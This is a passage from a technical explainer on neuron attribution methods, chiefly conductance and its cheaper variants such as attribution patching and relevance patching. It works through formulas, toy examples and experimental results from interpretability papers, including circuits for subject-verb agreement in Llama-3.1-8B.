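Conductance divides a particular output among the neurons, which neither a probe nor ablation does. If an image classifier scores a photograph 12 for "cheeseburger" and a black image 0, conductance estimates how many of those 12 points came through each neuron. It builds on integrated gradients, an earlier method that divides the score among the pixels.

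### Integrated gradients

The simplest way to find out which pixels mattered is to look at the gradient of the output with respect to each one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example where this fails. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1, where it is said to have saturated. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, which suggests that x doesn't matter, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

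Their solution was to add up the gradients over a series of inputs instead of using only the last one. The researcher first chooses a baseline x′, an input that is supposed to contain no information, such as a black image. They then blend it with the actual input x in increasing proportions:

blended input = x′ + α(x − x′), with α going from 0 to 1

With a black baseline, α = 0.3 gives a copy of the photograph at 30% of its brightness. The integrated gradient of pixel i is

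IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the output. The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the term in front is the distance that the pixel moved. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 blended inputs.

The integrated gradients of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), the full change in output. This property, called completeness, holds because the total change in a function along a path is the sum of its small changes. It also means that the scores have the same units as the output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives meaning to each score's size and sign. For example, a pixel with a score of −0.2 lowered the output by 0.2 along the path.

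Every path from the baseline to the input gives the same total, but different paths divide it differently. Suppose F = x₁ × x₂, and both inputs go from 0 to 1. If they rise together in a straight line, each gets 1/2. If x₁ rises first, x₂ gets the full 1, because increasing x₁ has no effect while x₂ is still 0.

Averaging over the two orders would also give 1/2 each, which is the Shapley value. But integrated gradients and the Shapley value don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues considered F = min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ going from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 3. Along the straight line, x₁ is always the smaller of the two, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit, while the Shapley value is 1/2 for each. They called the choice between these answers somewhat subjective, but preferred the straight line because it is the simplest path and gives equal scores to inputs that play identical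 roles.

### From pixels to neurons

A pixel can affect the output only by changing the neurons in the layers between them. Dhamdhere and colleagues used this fact to divide each pixel's integrated gradient among the neurons of a hidden layer. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient for pixel i is a sum with one term per neuron:

∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂F/∂yⱼ) × (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ)

Here yⱼ is the activation of neuron j. Each term multiplies the pixel's effect on the neuron by the neuron's effect on the output. Keeping only the term for one neuron y, and putting it into the formula for integrated gradients, gives the neuron's conductance for pixel i:

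Condᵢ(y) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

The neuron's total conductance is the sum over all pixels:

Cond(y) = Σᵢ Condᵢ(y)

Dhamdhere and colleagues ranked neurons by their total conductance and used the separate values for each pixel to see which parts of an image a neuron responded to. For a filter, they added up the conductances of all its neurons.

The total also has a simpler form. As α increases, each pixel changes at a rate of xᵢ − xᵢ′, so adding up (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂y/∂xᵢ over the pixels gives the rate at which the neuron's own activation changes. Therefore

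Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (dy/dα) dα

This version of conductance multiplies the change in the neuron's activation at each small step along the path by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, then adds up the products. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) derived it in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, and it is much faster to compute.

Adding up the conductances of every neuron in a layer restores the full sum in the chain rule, so

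Σⱼ Cond(yⱼ) = Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Each layer's conductances add up to this same total, so adding conductances from different layers would count the same change more than once. The proof applies only when every route from the input to the output goes through the layer. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries information around each MLP layer, so the conductances of that layer's neurons add up only to the part of the change that goes through it.

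### Neurons whose gradient is zero at the input

Dhamdhere and colleagues used a network with a single input x to show why the whole path matters. The network computes y = 2x and outputs z = min(y, 1). (The paper prints "max", but only "min" produces the saturation it describes.) The baseline is x = 0 and the actual input is x = 1, so y goes from 0 to 2 and the output goes from 0 to 1.

At the actual input, y is 2 and the output has reached its limit, so the gradient of z with respect to y is zero. Gradient times activation, a common quick score, is therefore 0 × 2 = 0, even though the entire change in output went through y. The table shows how to calculate the conductance in four steps.

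| x | Change in y | Gradient of z with respect to y | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 1, which is the full change in output.

The same reasoning explains why conductance splits the credit between two redundant neurons. If the output is min(y₁ + y₂, 1) and both activations rise together from 0 to 1, the output reaches its limit when each is at 0.5, so each neuron has a conductance of 0.5.

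Gradient times activation can also be much too high. Suppose a neuron y = x feeds into an output of max(y − 1, 0), and x goes from 0 to 1.1. The output is only 0.1. The gradient at the input is 1 and the activation is 1.1, so the score is 1.1, eleven times the whole output. The conductance is 0.1, because the gradient is zero until y reaches 1. (Dhamdhere and colleagues print an input slightly below 1, but there the gradient is zero and both scores agree.)

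### Internal influence and the dispute over completeness

A few months before the conductance paper, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, proposed a score called internal influence. It is the average gradient of the output with respect to a neuron, over whatever inputs the researcher is interested in. These could be a single photograph, all photographs of cats, or the blended inputs between a baseline and a photograph. In the last case, the only difference from conductance is that the formula doesn't multiply the gradient by the change in the neuron's activation:

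internal influence = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) dα

This can change the sign of the score. Suppose a layer's only neuron computes y = −x and the network outputs y. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The neuron's conductance is −1, but its internal influence is +1. Dhamdhere and colleagues considered the positive score an error, since the layer's only neuron should not have a score with the opposite sign to the change in output.

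Leino and colleagues saw no reason why influence scores should add up to the change in output, the property called completeness. They distinguished influence, which measures how sensitive the output is to a neuron, from attribution, which divides up an output. They also pointed out that some established measures in game theory don't satisfy completeness.

They are right that +1 is not an error, because raising y by a small amount would raise the output by the same amount, which is what influence measures. But a neuron can have a high influence without contributing to the output in question. If its gradient is 5 and its activation is the same at every point on the path, its internal influence is 5 and its conductance is 0. Someone who plans to adjust neurons may want to know about this neuron, but someone explaining a particular output can ignore it.

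Leino and colleagues tested their score on VGG16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. For a given class, they kept the neurons in one layer with the most positive and most negative influence and set the rest of the layer to zero. They then measured recall, the share of that class's images that the reduced network recognised. For five randomly chosen classes, the original network's recall ranged from 0.14 to 0.65. With fewer than a quarter of the layer's 4,096 neurons, recall ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, and precision stayed at 1. Choosing neurons by average activation instead gave recall of 0.21 to 0.79. They selected the numbers of neurons that gave the best recall, which probably inflates the results, but they did the same for the activation ranking.

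### What the axioms prove

The conference version of the conductance paper, published in 2019, supports the method with four axioms, which are properties that a good neuron score should have:

1. Linearity: if the part of the network above the layer is a weighted sum of two functions, each neuron's score is the same weighted sum of its scores for the two functions.
2. Insensitivity: a neuron whose activation never affects the output gets a score of zero.
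3. Completeness: the scores in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′).
4. Partition consistency: if the inputs and neurons divide into separate groups, so that each group of neurons depends only on its own group of inputs, then each group of neurons gets the same total score as its inputs.

Dhamdhere and colleagues proved three theorems about these axioms. The first is that any method satisfying linearity, insensitivity and completeness must add up gradients along a path, or take a weighted average over several paths. The path goes through the layer's possible activations, from their values on the baseline to their values on the actual input. The proof covers only activations that take a limited set of discrete values. Dhamdhere and colleagues expected a version for continuous activations to need much more advanced mathematics.

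This theorem leaves the choice of path open. The second theorem shows that, when integrated gradients provides the scores for the inputs, no single path satisfies partition consistency if it ignores how the lower part of the network computes the activations. This rules out the obvious candidate, a straight line through the hidden layer, which treats the neurons as if they were the network's inputs.

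The example behind the theorem has two inputs and two neurons:

y₁ = x₁², y₂ = x₂, F = √y₁ × y₂

Both inputs go from 0 to 1. F equals x₁ × x₂ over this range, so integrated gradients gives each input 1/2. Since y₁ depends only on x₁ and y₂ depends only on x₂, partition consistency requires each neuron to get 1/2 as well.

Conductance satisfies this requirement. At any point on the path, x₁ and x₂ both equal α, so y₁ = α² and y₂ = α. The gradient with respect to y₁ is y₂/(2√y₁) = 1/2, and y₁ changes at a rate of 2α. The gradient with respect to y₂ is √y₁ = α, and y₂ changes at a rate of 1:

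Cond(y₁) = ∫₀¹ ½ × 2α dα = 1/2

Cond(y₂) = ∫₀¹ α × 1 dα = 1/2

On a straight line through the hidden layer, y₁ and y₂ both equal α. The gradients are now √α/2 and √α:

score of y₁ = ∫₀¹ √α/2 dα = 1/3

score of y₂ = ∫₀¹ √α dα = 2/3

(The paper prints 2/3 for y₁, but any value other than 1/2 proves the point.) The scores differ because squaring delays the rise of y₁. When the inputs are halfway, y₁ is 0.25 and y₂ is 0.5. The straight line passes through the point where both are 0.5, which the neurons never reach as the inputs rise together.

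The proof of the second theorem relies on an earlier claim that integrated gradients is the only single-path method with certain properties. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, cite work showing that other single-path methods also have those properties. They also found a mistake in a related claim by Sundararajan and colleagues, which applied a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a project. That theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand rises, but a network's output can fall as an input increases. These problems have little effect on the conductance paper, because its proof requires only the much weaker claim that a different path gives different scores for some function.

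The third theorem is that conductance satisfies all four axioms. However, Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't proved it was the only method that does, and that a proof would need another axiom. Partition consistency applies only when a network divides into separate groups of inputs and neurons, which large networks rarely do.

An appendix to the paper says that DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and Deep SHAP also satisfy the axioms. These methods pass scores backwards from the output using special rules in place of ordinary gradients. Dhamdhere and colleagues objected to them because a neuron's score can depend on how the network implements the rest of the calculation. Suppose F = y₁ × y₂, with y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂, and both inputs go from 0 to 1. Each neuron gets a score of 1/2. If y₂ is replaced with two neurons that each output √x₂, and all three activations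 are multiplied together, the network computes the same function and y₁ doesn't change, but these methods give each of the three neurons 1/3. Conductance still gives y₁ a score of 1/2, and each of the new neurons gets 1/4.

The theorems therefore show that conductance is a consistent way to extend integrated gradients to hidden layers. Arora and colleagues call it arguably the most principled way, although they note that recent benchmarks don't include it. The theorems can't show that integrated gradients was the right method to extend. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that several sets of axioms lead to the straight-line formula, but that each fixes the path in advance.

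### Choosing filters for a classifier

Dhamdhere and colleagues also tested whether conductance selects useful neurons, using an Inception network trained on ImageNet and four sets of five labels. One set contained dog breeds, another contained types of boat and ship, and the other two contained randomly chosen labels, such as meerkat, toaster and cheeseburger. Each label had about 50 images, with 30 for selecting filters and training a classifier, and 20 for testing it.

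For each image, they computed the conductance of every filter in nine layers, using the label's score before the network converts scores into probabilities. They combined these values for each label, picked the filters with the highest combined values for any label, and trained a linear classifier on those filters alone. They then repeated the procedure with activation, gradient times activation and internal influence in place of conductance.

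The second test used a network that sorts questions into five types by the kind of answer they need, such as a number, a date or a list. Dhamdhere and colleagues selected filters using 2,265 questions and tested the classifiers on another 566. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the image results combined over the four sets of labels.

| Score used to select filters | Images, 5 filters | Images, 20 filters | Questions, 5 filters | Questions, 20 filters |
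|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.52 | 60.45 | 54.17 | 92.09 |
| Gradient times activation | 56.94 | 84.39 | 73.16 | 91.38 |
| Internal influence | 48.50 | 72.50 | 80.58 | 91.45 |
| Conductance | 68.85 | 87.79 | 86.58 | 93.64 |

Conductance scored highest in every column, and its lead was widest with five filters. With 20 filters, it beat the next best score by only 3.4 points on images and about 1.6 points on questions, so short lists are a better test of the methods, as they are with probes.

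The image results are too uncertain to justify two decimal places. The percentages for the two label sets reported separately are consistent with test sets of 82 and 84 images, so one image changes accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points. On boats and ships, conductance with five filters scored 48.78% and internal influence 45.12%, or 40 correct images to 37. With 15 filters, internal influence was ahead by one image. Most of conductance's overall advantage must have come from the other sets. On the random labels reported separately, conductance scored 88.10% with five filters, compared with 67.86% for gradient times activation.

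These tests also involve less transfer than the sentiment experiments. The image network had already learned to recognise all 20 labels, and conductance measured each filter's contribution to those labels' scores. The question network had also already learned to predict the five types. Good results show that conductance can find the filters a network uses for its own classes, but not that it would find useful filters for a new task. Dhamdhere and colleagues didn't test random filters or a ranking from a sparse probe, either of which would have made the numbers easier to interpret.

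Lundstrom and colleagues provide separate evidence from ResNet-152, another ImageNet classifier. They averaged the conductance of each filter or neuron over the training images, then set these units to zero in order of their scores. In an early convolutional layer, removing the units with the highest conductance first quickly ruined accuracy, while removing those with the lowest first did less damage than removing units at random. In the next-to-last layer, the order made little difference to overall accuracy. But when they averaged conductance over pictures of lemons only, removing the highest-ranked units first quickly reduced accuracy on lemons in both layers.

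They also used conductance to find neurons responsible for one part of an image, by adding up each neuron's conductance over only the pixels in that region. In a photograph of two traffic lights, they chose the one on the right and removed the top 1% of neurons for that region from a convolutional layer. The network's probability for "traffic light" rose from 0.981 to 0.996, but its integrated gradients were now concentrated on the light on the left. Removing the top 1% by total conductance lowered the probability to 0.939 and scattered the integrated gradients over the image. The result comes from one photograph, but it shows that the separate values for each pixel can be used to answer questions that the total can't.

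### Filters for negation

Dhamdhere and colleagues used these separate values to study whether a sentiment classifier can handle phrases like "not bad". The network has 256 filters, each covering three to six words at a time. Across about 4,000 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, nearly all the filters contributed to either positive or negative sentiment, but not both.

To find filters for negation, Dhamdhere and colleagues started with the sentence "this is not good" and looked for filters with a high conductance for the words "not good". Three filters qualified, but they might do something different in other sentences, so the researchers ran the network on the 4,000 sentences and listed examples where any of the three had a high conductance. They then repeated the search with "not bad" and found a different set of filters.

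The filters for "not bad" seem to be mostly about negation. Nine of the ten sentences the paper lists for them contain a negative word such as "never", "nothing" or "can't", often in praise like "it's never boring". The tenth describes a film as slightly less successful than an earlier one. The filters for "not good" are harder to describe. Their sentences include some negations and some faint praise, such as "mildly amusing", but others have no obvious connection with either.

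Dhamdhere and colleagues concluded that the network understands negation and has filters dedicated to it. The examples support only the claim that some filters contribute strongly when a sentence contains a negation. The lists include only sentences with high conductance, so they don't show how many negated sentences had low conductance through these filters. The researchers also didn't remove the filters to test whether the network would then classify "not bad" as negative. The search still produced a useful shortlist, because it started with one four-word sentence and narrowed 256 filters to a handful with a plausible common theme.

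### The choice of baseline

Conductance measures change from a baseline, so a different baseline can produce a different shortlist of neurons. If the baseline is a black image, integrated gradients assigns no attribution to black pixels in the input, because xᵢ − xᵢ′ is zero for them. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a blackbird, whose black pixels get no attribution even if the network uses the bird's colour to classify it.

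Conductance scores for neurons have the same problem. If a neuron depends only on pixels that are black in the photograph, its activation stays the same all along the path and its conductance is zero. With a white baseline, the neuron's activation would change, and its conductance could be among the highest in the layer.

The choice of baseline can make a large difference. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs, measuring how well the pixel scores predict the effects of adding and removing pixels. The measure was 0.156 with an image of zeros as the baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The test covered pixels rather than neurons, but conductance uses the same path and is likely to be similarly sensitive to the baseline.

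One response is to average conductance over several baselines, such as randomly chosen training images. The conductances in a layer then add up to the difference between F(x) and the average output on the baselines. A neuron also no longer gets a low score just because one baseline matches the input.

Another is to choose a baseline that fits the question, as with counterfactual ablation. For medical images, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) recommends a version of the same image without the disease. Ideally, the two images differ only in the diseased area, so all other pixels get a score of zero. Similarly, a researcher could use "The key on the table" as the baseline for "The keys on the table". The conductances would divide up the change in the model's preference for a plural verb, and neurons that respond equally to both sentences would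 get zero. Language model studies often use vectors of zeros instead, as *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) does. That baseline suits a much broader question, which is what the words contribute compared with no words at all.

### Inputs that exist only on the path

Even with a sensible baseline, most of the inputs on the path are artificial. A photograph at 30% brightness could pass for a real picture taken in poor light, but a point halfway between a vector of zeros and the vector for "keys" doesn't correspond to any word. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises the same concern about models of physical systems, where a path between two realistic states can pass through physically meaningless ones. The network never saw these artificial inputs in training, and its gradients there may have little to do with how it normally works. Leino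 and colleagues made a similar criticism of integrated gradients and designed internal influence to depend only on the inputs the researcher selects.

Artificial inputs can distort the scores of neurons in a way that doesn't happen with pixels. On a straight path, each pixel moves steadily in one direction, and a pixel with the same value at both ends never moves at all. A neuron's activation can rise and then fall back, as Lundstrom and colleagues noted. Suppose a layer has two neurons, a and d, and the output is their product:

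a = x, d = x(1 − x), F = a × d

The input goes from 0 to 1. At both ends d is 0, so the output is 0 at both ends as well. In between, d rises to 0.25 and falls again, and the output reaches about 0.15 before returning to 0. The gradient with respect to a is d, and the gradient with respect to d is a, so the conductances are

Cond(a) = ∫₀¹ x(1 − x) dx = 1/2 − 1/3 = +1/6

Cond(d) = ∫₀¹ x(1 − 2x) dx = 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6

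The scores add up to 0, as completeness requires, because the output at x = 1 equals the output at the baseline. Setting either neuron to zero at x = 1 also leaves the output at 0. The scores of +1/6 and −1/6 come entirely from inputs between the baseline and x = 1. They correctly describe how the output rose and fell along the path, but they are misleading as an explanation of the output at x = 1.

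A straight line through the hidden layer avoids the problem here. On that path d stays at 0, so both neurons score zero, which agrees with ablation. But in the example behind the second theorem, the same kind of path gave scores of 1/3 and 2/3, which conflict with the scores of the inputs. Conductance keeps the scores of neurons and inputs consistent, but it also counts activity that occurs only on blended inputs.

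A neuron that is active on dim versions of a photograph but silent on the photograph itself could therefore end up on the shortlist, even though a researcher would find nothing in the photograph that it responds to. The researcher can find the clearest cases by comparing each shortlisted neuron's activation on the baseline with its activation on the actual input. If the two are equal, any conductance must come from changes that reversed along the path. For other neurons, it helps to plot the running total of conductance as α goes from 0 to 1. If the total climbs far above its final value and then drops, or if most of it builds up over a narrow range of blended inputs, the researcher should recompute the score with a different baseline before inspecting the neuron.

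## Cheaper attribution scores for neurons in language models

Conductance in its original form takes too much computation for a language model. The formula uses the gradient of the output with respect to each neuron and the gradient of each neuron with respect to every input, and a backward pass gives the second kind for only one neuron at a time. Dhamdhere and colleagues had to write extra gradient operators to compute it, and they reported that it didn't scale very well. The scores used for language models still multiply a change in activation by a gradient, but they use fewer or simpler gradients.

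### Conductance for a whole layer at once

Shrikumar and colleagues removed the main obstacle when they derived the simplified formula for total conductance. They recognised it as integrated gradients applied to the hidden layer, along the path that the activations really follow as the input moves away from the baseline. In practice, a sum over n steps replaces the integral:

Cond(y) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ × (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁), with i going from 1 to n

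Here yᵢ is the neuron's activation on the i-th blended input, y₀ is its activation on the baseline, and gᵢ is the gradient of the output with respect to the neuron on the i-th blended input. The gradient changes along the path, so every step needs its own forward and backward pass. But each backward pass gives the gradients for all the neurons, so the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of neurons.

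With 50 steps, 1,000 prompts take 50,000 forward and 50,000 backward passes. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to around 150,000 forward passes. Ablating every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B one at a time on the same prompts takes 459 million forward passes, roughly 3,000 times as many.

Using too few steps makes the sum inaccurate. In the saturating network from the previous section, where y = 2x and the output is min(y, 1), the true conductance is 1. The sum is 0 with one step, 0.67 with three, 0.89 with nine and 0.98 with 51. A simple check is to double the number of steps and see whether the top-ranked neurons change.

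Shrikumar and colleagues tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They took the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from those on a black image, set them to their black-image values, and compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.5 with ten steps and 255.7 with 100. Most of the error therefore arose because the effect of removing some of the neurons needn't equal the sum of their scores, not because ten steps were too few.

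Multiplying the gradient on the actual image by the total change in activation did just as well, with an error of 255.3. It took 14 seconds, compared with 564 seconds for conductance with ten steps and 1,083 seconds with 100, although better batching would have reduced the difference. Shrikumar and colleagues advised against relying on this result elsewhere, because the shortcut fails when a neuron's effect saturates.

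Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, has a neuron conductance function that takes 50 steps by default. It returns the conductance of each input through one chosen neuron, so it can show which words acted through a neuron already on the shortlist. It isn't suited to making the shortlist, because scoring one layer of Llama-3.1-8B would take 14,336 separate calls, while the sum above covers the whole layer.

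### Paths that start at the neurons

In recent work on language models, Arora and colleagues found two other versions of integrated gradients for neurons, both slightly different from conductance.

The first, IG-inputs, uses the same blended inputs as conductance. It averages the neuron's gradient over the steps and multiplies by the total change in activation, whereas conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by that step's change in activation. The two scores are the same if the activation changes at a constant rate, but they can differ a lot if it rises and falls.

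The other version, IG-activations, leaves the input alone and changes the neurons directly:

score = (v − v′) × ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂v dα, with the activation set to v′ + α(v − v′)

Here v is the neuron's activation on the actual input, v′ is its baseline activation, and m is the metric, such as a logit difference. The baseline can be zero or the neuron's activation on a counterfactual sentence.

If only one neuron's activation changes, this integral equals the effect of ablation, because it adds up the small changes in m as the activation goes from v′ to v. It then has no advantage over setting the neuron to v′. The method saves computation when all the neurons in a layer change together, because each backward pass then helps compute the score of every neuron in the layer. Each score is then the neuron's share of the effect of replacing the whole layer's activations, rather than the effect of ablating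 that neuron alone.

The table gives these scores for four small networks from the previous section, with baseline activations of zero. For networks with two neurons, it gives a score for each neuron.

| Score | min(y, 1), y = 2x | min(y₁ + y₂, 1), y₁ = y₂ = x | a × d, a = x, d = x(1 − x) | √y₁ × y₂, y₁ = x₁², y₂ = x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | +1/6, −1/6 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| IG-inputs | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | +1/6, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
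| IG-activations, whole layer | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1 |
| Change in output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the third network, IG-inputs gives scores that add up to 1/6 even though the output doesn't change, so it can lose completeness.

IG-activations keeps completeness for the layer and avoids blended inputs, but its straight path doesn't reflect how the layers below produce the activations, which is why the scores in the fourth network are unequal. It is a reasonable way to shortlist neurons, but it doesn't show which words acted through a neuron.

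### Knowledge neurons

The best-known use of a path through the activations is a search for neurons that store facts. Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, scored MLP neurons by how much they raise the probability of a correct answer:

score = v × ∫₀¹ ∂P(answer)/∂v dα, with the activation set to αv

This is IG-activations with a baseline of zero and a probability as the metric. For a prompt like "The capital of France is", the answer would be "Paris". *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (Onami, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains that Dai and colleagues then suppressed or amplified the selected neurons to check that they affected the model's answers. Many later studies used the same approach to look for neurons tied to social bias, particular languages or cultures.

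The suppression test provides limited evidence that the neurons store a fact. The path used to score the neurons starts with them set to zero, so a drop in the answer's probability when they are zeroed mostly confirms that the score predicts the effect of ablation. A neuron that promotes city names in general could pass the test without storing anything about France. Ruling this out requires testing the same neurons on other facts and other tasks, which Onami and colleagues note that such studies often fail to do.

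Finding the neurons also doesn't establish where to change a fact. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* cites evidence that causally locating a fact doesn't straightforwardly show where to edit it, and warns that editing a weight matrix may affect other behaviours that use it. "Knowledge neuron" is therefore best understood as describing how a neuron was selected, which leaves open whether it stores a fact.

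### Using a single gradient

With only one step, evaluated at the actual input, every score in this family becomes a single product:

score = (v − v′) × ∂m/∂v

Multiplying the metric's gradient with respect to a neuron's activation by v − v′ estimates how far the metric would fall if the activation went from v to v′, assuming the metric changes linearly. With v′ = 0, the estimate is gradient times activation. When v′ is the neuron's activation on a counterfactual input, researchers call the method attribution patching, because it estimates the result of patching in that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of every neuron for one pair of inputs, so 1,000 pairs take 2,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes.

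The estimate works well for small changes and for parts of the network that are nearly linear. Otherwise it can miss important neurons.

One source of error in the gradient estimate is saturation, which is common in attention layers. A later attention head may place almost all of its weight on one token because of what an earlier neuron contributed. Suppose the head attends to two tokens, and one scores 10 higher than the other. Its weight on the higher-scoring token is 0.99995, and a small change in the score barely changes that weight. If removing the neuron eliminated the score difference, the weight would fall to 0.5, but the fall estimated from the gradient is only 0.00045, more than a thousand times too small.

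The other problem is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the correct answer's logit by 2.0 directly but lowers it by 1.5 through a later layer, so removing the neuron would lower the logit by 0.5. If the gradient overstates the negative effect as 2.0, the two effects cancel and the neuron gets a score of zero. This can easily happen in language models, where later layers often oppose earlier signals.

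Kramár and colleagues (2024) developed a variant called AtP* to reduce both kinds of false negative. It recomputes the attention weights after the change instead of relying on their gradient. It also repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient at a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results so that opposite effects are less likely to cancel. The extra passes add computation, but the total is still far less than ablating each neuron would take.

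### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the single backward pass but changes the gradient. Arora and colleagues developed it at the same time as Jafari and colleagues (2025), who named it. The forward pass runs as normal, but the backward pass holds certain quantities constant at their forward-pass values, which makes most of the network linear for that input.

| Operation | What it computes | What RelP changes in the backward pass |
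|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Divides the residual stream by its overall size | Holds the divisor constant |
| Activation function (SiLU) | Multiplies its input by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the input | Holds the gate constant |
| Attention | Adds up information from several tokens, using attention weights | Holds the weights constant |
| Multiplication in a gated MLP | Multiplies two weighted sums | Halves the gradient to each sum |

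Doubling every number in the residual stream leaves the normalised numbers the same. This causes a serious problem with ordinary gradients, because the gradient-times-activation scores for the whole stream add up to zero, however much the stream contributes to the output. The rule for normalisation fixes this by treating the divisor as a constant, so that the scores add up to the actual contribution.

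The SiLU activation function causes a similar problem. It reaches its lowest value, about −0.28, at an input of −1.28. Its slope there is zero, so an ordinary gradient attributes nothing to whatever produced that input. RelP treats the gate as a constant, which is 0.22 at this input, so the whole output, 0.22 × (−1.28) = −0.28, is attributed to whatever produced the input.

Multiplication needs a different rule because multiplying each factor by its gradient credits it with the whole product. If the two sums in a gated MLP are 2 and 3, their product is 6. The gradient is 3 for the first sum and 2 for the second, so each gets a score of 6, for a total of 12. Halving the gradients gives each sum a score of 3, which adds up to the correct total of 6. Without this "half rule", a contribution that passed through five gated layers would be 32 times too large. Arora and colleagues proved that these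 rules keep the total score the same from layer to layer, as integrated gradients does, but with one backward pass instead of many.

The score itself is the same product as before, using the modified gradient:

RelP score = (v − v′) × (modified gradient of m with respect to v)

Holding quantities constant also has a drawback, because RelP can't credit a neuron for changing them. If a neuron matters only because it makes a later attention head attend to the subject of a sentence, its effect goes through the attention weights and its RelP score is zero. Similarly, a neuron gets almost no credit for keeping a later neuron switched off, because the later neuron's gate is close to zero. Ablation would reveal both kinds of neuron, and AtP* was designed to catch those that work through attention.

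### How well a small set of neurons reproduces a behaviour

Arora and colleagues compared RelP with integrated gradients on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. They used pairs of unfinished sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The parents" and "The parent". In some, another noun or a relative clause separates the subject from the verb. For each of four templates, they used 300 pairs to score the neurons and 40 others for testing. The metric was the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb forms.

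They took the neurons with the highest scores as a circuit, a small part of the model that is supposed to account for a behaviour. To evaluate it, they used two measures based on mean ablation:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the intact model − m with nothing)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the intact model − m with nothing)

"With nothing" means that every unit of the kind under study is set to its mean. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the behaviour by itself, and a completeness of 0, because the behaviour disappears without it. (This is unrelated to the completeness property of integrated gradients.) Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the intact model and 1 with nothing. If it is 4.8 with only the circuit, faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95. If it is 1.4 without the circuit, completeness is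 0.4/4 = 0.1.

Measuring both faithfulness and completeness helps detect circuits that leave out redundant neurons. If two sets of neurons are interchangeable, a circuit containing only one of them could have a faithfulness of 1. But the other set would preserve the behaviour when the circuit was removed, so completeness would be far from 0.

They first used IG-activations to compare circuits made of an MLP layer's activations, meaning its neurons, with circuits made of the coordinates of the layer's output, which sum the neurons' contributions. Circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of outputs with similar faithfulness and completeness. The activations' scores were more spread out, with more outliers, so fewer activations added up to the same effect. The highest-scoring outputs also came mostly from the last two layers, while the highest-scoring activations came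 from throughout the model. Earlier studies had often used the outputs, which may partly explain the belief that neurons are a poor basis for circuits.

Neuron circuits found with integrated gradients were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder latents. RelP closed the gap, and about 200 neurons came close to perfect faithfulness and completeness. It used one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients. RelP also did better when the researchers scored neurons against a baseline of zero instead of counterfactual sentences, and when they evaluated the circuits with zero ablation instead of mean ablation. Scoring without counterfactuals matters for less artificial tasks, where a matching counterfactual may not exist.

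The number of different neurons may be smaller than 200, because Arora and colleagues counted a neuron separately at each token. One neuron in layer 19, for example, ranked highly at the subject, at the preposition after it and at the last word before the verb. The attention layers also kept working throughout, so the neurons did not reproduce the behaviour on their own.

RelP's advantage was less clear on larger components. Arora and colleagues compared the methods on five tasks from the MIB benchmark, which scores connections between attention heads and whole MLP layers. They measured the average distance between faithfulness and 1 over circuits of different sizes, so lower is better. RelP and ordinary attribution patching both scored 0.08, the two versions of integrated gradients scored 0.10 and 0.16, and random selection scored 0.74. The researchers reported only their best variant of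 RelP, so these results don't show that it beats a plain gradient for large components. The evidence for using RelP on individual neurons comes mainly from the agreement task.

### Agreement at the top of the ranking

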